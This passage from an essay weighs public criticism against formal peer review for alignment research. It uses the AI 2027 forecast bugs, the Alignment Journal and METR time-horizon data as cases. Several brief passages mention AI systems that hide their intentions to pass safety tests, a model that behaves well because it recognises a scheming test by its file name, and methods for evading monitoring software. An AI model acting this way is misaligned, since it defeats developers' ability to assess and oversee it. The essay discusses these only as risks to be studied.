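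4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula then produces meaningless numbers. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon doesn't affect this date. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

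Lifland and his colleagues published their full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December 2025. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings are supposed to get easier as AI gets more capable. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so by that logic its first doubling should take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it doesn't show that AI progress will follow it.

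They also defended the infinity. METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so an AI that outperformed people at coding tasks of every length would have no limit on this scale. That seems right if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration has already begun or will start only once AI is far more capable.

METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, some by ignoring a few points. The curves' predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from less than a year to never, including about ten years. The forecasters agreed with this criticism and said it would have fit on their own blog, but they still thought a rough model was better than intuition alone.

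The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Lifland estimated that research was going at 1.1 times its normal pace in 2025 and would reach 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards to 2022 using another forecaster's figures, it implied that research had gone at about 0.6 times the normal pace, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down.

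The cause was a bug in the code, which calculated the speed at the halfway point as √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the extra speed due to AI, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing this alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

The forecasters did not find the bug immediately. Lifland first replied in a comment under the critique, where he wrote that he and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had not had time to study this section and probably never would, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. Titotal had noticed the symptom and blamed an unjustified equation, but the forecasters eventually worked out what had gone wrong.

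The team had shared a graph of rising time horizons that their model had not produced. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. They apologised, and later found a bug in the graph's code. They maintained that the mistake had understated their case, because the graph predicted faster progress in 2025 than the model did, which made new results look less impressive.

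The critique also contained a mistake. The more complicated version of the model started from a forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. At first titotal said the write-up had omitted these dates, and called this a falsehood. The dates were in a table, and titotal corrected the post and apologised. The forecasters agreed that the write-up had been unclear, and clarified it.

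### What changed, and what didn't

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and it gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing all the problems they had pointed out, and a few the team had found itself, moved the median in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The new date may still be wrong because it depends on the disputed curve, but a correction of more than two years is large for a forecast about the next few years.

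Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment that the critique would not significantly change their overall median. They later edited the comment to say that it might.

The team also removed an argument that titotal had shown supported the opposite of what they intended. They rewrote several confusing passages and dropped the RE-Bench step from their next model. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

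One of these changes began when a commenter on titotal's LessWrong post complained that the forecast looked like a straightforward projection from data when it depended heavily on the authors' intuitions. Lifland replied that he was reluctant to add a prominent disclaimer because some people might then think the forecast was useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The team later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

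The two sides still disagree about whether the model was bad. By the December reply, the forecasters thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than a 45% chance, while titotal saw little reason to expect such growth. They also disagree about what such models are for. In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a shaky model. Lifland answered that people have to assume something about AI anyway, for example when deciding whether to spend years at law school. Lifland is right that people can't avoid making an assumption, but a model with a hidden two-year error can give them false confidence in their decisions.

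Some of the argument was about tone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blogger reviewing the dispute praised the substance of titotal's post but objected to the word "bad" in its title and thought some of the demands for a close fit to past data went too far.

The correction was quick by journal standards. The critique appeared about eleven weeks after the forecast, and the full reply about six months after that. But the conditions were unusually good, because the code was public and only about 300 lines long, the authors paid for corrections, and the forecast was famous enough for a physicist to spend a lot of spare time on it.

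Even then, many people had missed the problems. The authors said hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication, though most probably never looked at the code. The blogger behind *The practical value of flawed models* had run the code and distrusted the curve enough to switch it off, but had not noticed several other problems that titotal found. Nobody seems to know how many of the original readers heard about the corrections.

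### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, which aims to combine the care of a good journal with the speed of a forum. In an April post on LessWrong, the journal argued that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and that conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and rely on rushed referees. It also said that workshops filter papers poorly and don't count as formal publications. Forum posts and preprints come out quickly, it said, but often only the most popular get deep expert review.

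That last complaint applies to AI 2027, which reached an enormous audience before the detailed criticism appeared. It also applies to Toby Ord's post about reinforcement learning, which drew plenty of attention but no audit of its numbers.

The journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers, and it expects most to receive between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles the total for an excellent report, and adds $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline. A competent review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The editors think an average of $3,000 per paper is reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost.

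They acknowledge that paying reviewers could cause problems. Reviewers may quarrel with editors over whether a report was excellent, and editors may favour their friends. Many government researchers can't accept the money, so the journal would let them donate it to charity, which is a weaker incentive.

The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to be that fast at first. That target will be hard to meet if reviewers take the full four weeks for their first report. To find suitable reviewers, the journal lists the papers under review on its website, where researchers can volunteer. It will also let reviewers use AI, and may buy them a specialised AI report on each paper for $30 to $50.

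While a paper is under review, the discussion is confidential and the reviewers are anonymous. The editors think people argue more honestly and less defensively in private. If they accept the paper, they will normally publish the reviewers' names and a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer describes, in one to three paragraphs, the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Authors can ask for changes to the abstract but can't insist on them. If they find it unacceptable, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing.

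An author who dislikes a public criticism can keep it out of the journal by giving up publication. The journal requires every submission to be online as a preprint, so a flawed paper might stay up without the reviewer's warning. A tentative rule would reduce this risk by letting reviewers adapt their comments and post them elsewhere.

The organisers tried some of these ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a reviewer abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. There was very little conflict between reviewers and authors over the abstracts, although the organisers had expected it. The first reports arrived promptly, but follow-up replies after the conference were slower. When the organisers described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their feedback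 on the scheme. They also had no unpaid group for comparison, so the trial is better evidence about whether reviewer abstracts are workable than about whether money improves reviews.

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers. It had eight senior editors and a year's funding from a philanthropic fund. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October, but by early December there was no sign that it had done so or published its first paper.

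The journal's scope is narrow. A paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument would. The editors want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work. They also want rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading AI systems.

The journal will normally reject benchmark and dataset papers without review. It will do the same with papers that test what a model can do or tends to do, unless they also make a theoretical or conceptual advance. It will treat reports of what researchers found inside a model the same way, unless they make a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal is unlikely to review work on AI governance for now, and one of the organisers has said that it does not yet plan to publish replications of experiments.

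That leaves out much of what alignment researchers produce, and probably forecasts like *AI 2027* too. The Unjournal might cover part of the gap. In April 2026 it asked its team whether it should evaluate more technical AI safety research, without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work.

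## Which model suits a fast field with high stakes

People who want better checking of alignment research usually argue that AI changes quickly and that a mistake could do great harm. The speed seems to favour public criticism, because a slow verdict may arrive too late to use. The high stakes seem to favour formal review, because somebody should check a claim before anyone acts on it. Speed and high stakes don't always go together. Web design changes quickly and little depends on it, while the rules for building bridges change slowly and lives depend on them.

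### How far AI moves during a review

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, measured at a 50% success rate rather than the 80% used for *AI 2027*. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 during a one-month review and about 5.7 (2^(9/3.6)) during a nine-month review. It grows by a factor of 1.9 in the 99 days AAAI took to reach its decisions, and 2.4 in the 141 days NeurIPS took.

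Nine months is only an assumption, but a reasonable one for a journal that asks for revisions. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) puts the usual wait at months to years. It cites a survey in which conservation biologists reported a median turnaround of 14 weeks and thought six weeks would be reasonable. Much of the wait is overhead, such as editors looking for referees and referees putting off the work. Aczel and colleagues report that longer delays often don't mean closer attention, so a journal could probably become much faster without giving referees less time to think.

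The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A 10% change would put the growth over nine months between 4.8-fold and 6.9-fold.

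An AI with a time horizon 5.7 times as long isn't necessarily 5.7 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty looked more regular for tasks longer than half an hour, so recent doublings of the horizon may at least be comparable with each other.

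Growth like this threatens only claims that depend on what models can do. Thornley's point about the coherence theorems holds as well after nine months as it did on the first day. A measurement of how often a particular model deceives its users also stays true of that model, but the assumption that the next model behaves the same way goes out of date.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The median paper used a model that scored 10.45 points lower on an index than the best one available at the time of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. In about half of the abstracts, the conclusions were nevertheless about "AI" in general.

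Slow review can't explain the whole gap, because a gap already existed when the researchers ran their tests. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers. For the 746 that stated it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They add that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a better model might fail the same test.

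A long review does the most harm to research on current models. The Alignment Journal mostly excludes this research, so it reviews the papers for which delay matters least.

### Whether one false assurance outweighs many good papers

Mastroianni's strong-link premise fits part of alignment research. If someone finds a method that reliably makes AI systems pursue the right goals, it won't matter much how many others failed. Deciding whether a particular AI is safe to release is closer to a weak-link problem, because a single false assurance could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

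Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why such an error might go uncorrected. Developers can't test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge what those answers imply. People are often bad at such judgements. In most sciences, later work exposes the mistake, as when experiments led physicists to abandon the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But a company that trusts an overoptimistic safety assessment may release the AI before anyone finds the error. The paper is mainly about research done by AI agents, though Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to make such errors too.

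*AI safety seems hard to measure*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, makes a similar contrast with car safety, where a good test result usually means the car is safe. An AI that passes a test may be safe, or it may have become good at hiding what it would do. Anthropic goes further on its alignment blog, saying that developers are unlikely to solve alignment well enough in time and even less likely to know that they have.

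These are good reasons to fear a false assurance, but one wrong paper usually isn't enough to cause a disaster if a company relies on several. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that an AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 170,000. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 30%.

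Bowkis and colleagues describe a case like the second one, in which ten papers share a theory of how models behave. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly compares seven safety techniques to see how far they fail in the same circumstances. How far alignment is a weak-link problem therefore depends partly on what the evidence has in common. A referee who reads one paper at a time may never notice that nine others make the same assumption, so somebody also needs to review the whole case for releasing the AI.

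Delay can be dangerous too. If a paper describes a real safety improvement and spends nine months in review, companies may release several models without that improvement.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how these drawbacks trade off. Its numbers are invented, so the results illustrate the argument but don't estimate anything about alignment research.

Suppose 30% of claims are wrong. While in use, a true claim yields a benefit of 1 per month and a wrong claim does harm of *h* per month. Critics remove some of the wrong claims one month after release, and the rest stay in use for 24 months. Review catches 60% of wrong claims and never rejects a true one. The loss is the benefit people miss while true claims wait, plus the harm that wrong claims do, averaged over all claims.

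If critics catch only 10% of wrong claims, the average wrong claim stands for 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 24 = 21.7 months. With *h* = 1, the losses are:

- **Open release:** 0.3 × 21.7 = 6.5.
- **Nine-month gate** (nobody sees the claim until it passes review): 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 21.7 = 6.3 + 2.6 = 8.9.
- **One-month gate:** 0.7 × 1 + 2.6 = 3.3.
- **Immediate release, with review finished within a month:** reviewers and critics both miss 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of wrong claims, so the loss is 0.3 × (0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 24) = 2.8.

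The table adds a case where wrong claims do more harm and one where critics are much better.

| Arrangement | Critics catch 10%, *h* = 1 | Critics catch 10%, *h* = 5 | Critics catch 90%, *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 6.5 | 32.6 | 1.0 |
| Nine-month gate | 8.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
| One-month gate | 3.3 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| Immediate release, reviewed within a month | 2.8 | 13.9 | 0.6 |

The choice between open release and a nine-month gate depends mostly on *h*, the harm a wrong claim does relative to the good a true one does, and on the share of wrong claims that critics catch. If critics catch 10% of wrong claims, the gate is better when *h* is above about 1.6. If they catch 90%, *h* has to be more than ten.

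High stakes alone don't favour slow formal review. If a dangerous technology makes true claims five times as valuable and wrong ones five times as harmful, the losses under both models grow fivefold and their ranking stays the same. A defender of slow review has to argue that wrong claims do more harm than true ones do good. That is plausible for an assurance that an AI is safe to release, but less so for a suggestion about what to study next.

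The nine-month review never beats the one-month review here, because both are equally accurate in this model. A slower review might be more careful, but with *h* = 5 and weak critics, it would have to catch about 77% of wrong claims to match a one-month review that catches 60%. With *h* = 1, even a perfect nine-month review would lose 6.3, nearly twice as much as the one-month review.

Holding a paper back during its month of review is worthwhile only if *h* is above about 3.9. Below that, the benefit of using its true claims a month earlier exceeds the harm from the wrong claims that reviewers would catch.

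The case for a slow gate is slightly weaker in a fast field. If every claim became irrelevant 12 months after its authors finished it, true claims would lose most of their useful life in review, but wrong ones would also do harm for less time. With weak critics, the nine-month gate would then be better only if *h* were above 2.1, instead of 1.6.

Some of the assumptions favor review. The 60% is close to the share of errors three *BMJ* referees would find between them if all errors were equally hard to spot, which they aren't. Referees also reject good papers. If they suppressed 10% of true claims for the full 24 months, the loss under both one-month arrangements would rise by about 1.6. Those arrangements would still do better than open release when critics are weak, but open release would do much better when critics catch 90% of errors.

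Another assumption that favors public criticism is that a wrong claim does no harm once it is removed. Researchers go on citing retracted papers, so stopping a wrong claim before release is worth more than the table shows.

Public critics cover few preprints, which suggests that their success rate for an ordinary paper is closer to 10% than to 90%. It may be higher for a famous forecast with public code.

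### What can settle a claim

The kind of claim a paper makes also matters. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that people can test by experiment or mathematics from conceptual research, where they have to rely on "just thinking about it". He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy and futurism. Much alignment research is experimental, but some of its most influential claims are conceptual.

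Machine-checkable proofs are the easiest case to settle. A program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it, so the author can publish at once and nobody has to trust a referee or count votes. People still have to check that the theorem means what the paper claims. In the coherence dispute, the theorems were sound, but writers misstated what those theorems proved. Reviewers of a machine-checked proof can therefore spend their time on its assumptions and the author's account of the result. These may take only a few pages to state, even if the proof takes hundreds.

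Experiments that others can rerun come next. If the authors share their code and data and the model is still available, another team may be able to repeat the work in days. Aczel and colleagues describe a supercomputing conference where volunteers try to repeat the results in submitted papers and award badges when they succeed. Speed matters because companies withdraw old models, and outsiders may then be unable to repeat the test.

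A rerun will expose a bug or a lucky result, but it can repeat a design flaw without revealing it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested may see the name and behave well. Another team running the same file would get the same reassuring result. To catch the mistake, someone has to examine how the experiment works, and that person could be a journal's reviewer or an outside critic.

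Conceptual arguments may have no decisive test. A critic can refute one step, as Thornley did, without settling whether the conclusion is true. More time with referees won't necessarily help, because competent referees may disagree. Aczel and colleagues report that across 45 studies of peer review in general, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was only 0.34. The reviewers' reasons are therefore more useful than their verdict, and readers benefit if the strongest objection appears next to the paper. AI reviewers may not be much help yet. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's tests did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

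Events eventually test forecasts, sometimes before a journal could finish reviewing them. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. A nine-month review of the January prediction would have ended in October.

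But we can check a forecast only as precisely as we can measure the outcome. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Cotra's original guess may have been better than it looked in March, but the tasks changed, so the comparison is uncertain.

Reviewers can check the calculation behind a forecast before the outcome is known. Anyone could have found the bug in the *AI 2027* model's code on the day of publication. For forecasts, open release with public code and a reward for finding mistakes makes more sense than requiring formal review before publication.

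Safety assurances are the hardest to check in public, because companies keep much of the evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outside researchers access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Bloggers couldn't have checked those conclusions without that evidence, however many of them tried.

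METR had far more access than an ordinary referee, but less independence. Anthropic could redact the report, although METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. In a separate summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the draft, subject to METR's approval of the final text.

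Access didn't remove the need for judgement, either. METR says much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also concerned how much AI accelerates research, which is relevant to risk but is a different question from whether a particular model has the right goals.

### The best case for each pure model

Public criticism works best on its own when many capable people want to check a claim and have the means to. The critics then catch most errors within weeks, and formal review before publication would mainly delay true claims. Times Higher Education's *Yes peer review sucks attention economy hellscapes would be worse*, despite its title, also supports open comments, on the grounds that they limit the power of incompetent or malicious reviewers. That matters in a small field with unfamiliar ideas, where one hostile referee could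 hold up a paper that everyone else needs. Heesen and Bright's argument for sharing results early is also strongest when researchers could use a result on the next model but not on the one after it.

The case for formal review is strongest when few people can judge the claim, the evidence is confidential and a mistake could do serious harm. Formal review also has an advantage when publication itself is risky, such as when a paper describes a reliable way for an AI to evade the software that monitors it. A referee can warn that the method is too dangerous to share while the paper is still private. Public critics can raise the problem only after the method is out, when nobody can take it back.

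Most alignment papers don't fit either case well. They contain no dangerous secrets, so there is little reason to hold them back, but they attract too few critics for anyone to be confident that somebody has checked them.

### Aiming review at the work that matters most

One response is to release every manuscript and reserve scarce reviewing time for the claims where an error would matter most. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* proposes this for science in general. Every manuscript submitted to a journal would go into a central archive, along with its data, code, referees' reports and the editor's decision. The archive would also hold reviews written after publication, and reviewers could concentrate on the most promising, influential or high-stakes research. The paper argues that a thorough check takes more time and expertise than an editor and a few referees can provide.

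It also suggests reviewing studies when they are combined in evidence syntheses, such as meta-analyses, because someone who combines many studies has to decide how far to trust each one. In alignment, the closest equivalent is the case a company makes for releasing a model. Whoever assembles that case could list the papers it relies on, and reviewers could start with those. The reviewers would also be well placed to notice if several of the papers share an assumption.

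Targeting reviews at high-stakes claims could reduce losses more than reviewing claims at random. In the worked example, suppose one claim in five has *h* = 5, the rest have *h* = 1, and critics catch 10% of the wrong ones. With no review, the average loss is 11.7. If there are only enough reviewers for a fifth of the claims, reviewing a random fifth within a month of release reduces the loss to 10.4, while reviewing the high-stakes fifth reduces it to 8.0. Even if the organisers recognised only half of the high-stakes claims and used the remaining reviews on ordinary ones, the loss would fall to 9.5.

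Those claims will be hard to recognise. Popularity is a poor guide, and a claim can gain influence slowly over many years, as the coherence premise did. It would be better for a claim to qualify for review when a developer cites it as a reason to think a model is safe, or when other researchers begin to build on its method. Forecasts of whether a claim will replicate could also help, since the claims most worth reviewing are both important and likely to be wrong.

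Somebody would also have to do the reviewing. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* acknowledges that there is little infrastructure for review after publication and few incentives to take part. The infrastructure is beginning to appear. Aczel and colleagues cite Peer Community In, where researchers review and recommend preprints. More than 130 journals accept its recommendations, often without further review. The Alignment Journal's payments address the incentives, but only for papers within its scope.

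Review after publication could still come too late for a safety assurance. If *h* is very high, even a month of reliance on a false claim may be too long. The authors can still publish the paper at once, marked as unreviewed, while the company postpones any release that depends on it. Critics and reviewers could then work at the same time, and a wrong claim would do little harm in the meantime. But a journal can't make a company wait, because the company doesn't need the journal's permission to release a model.
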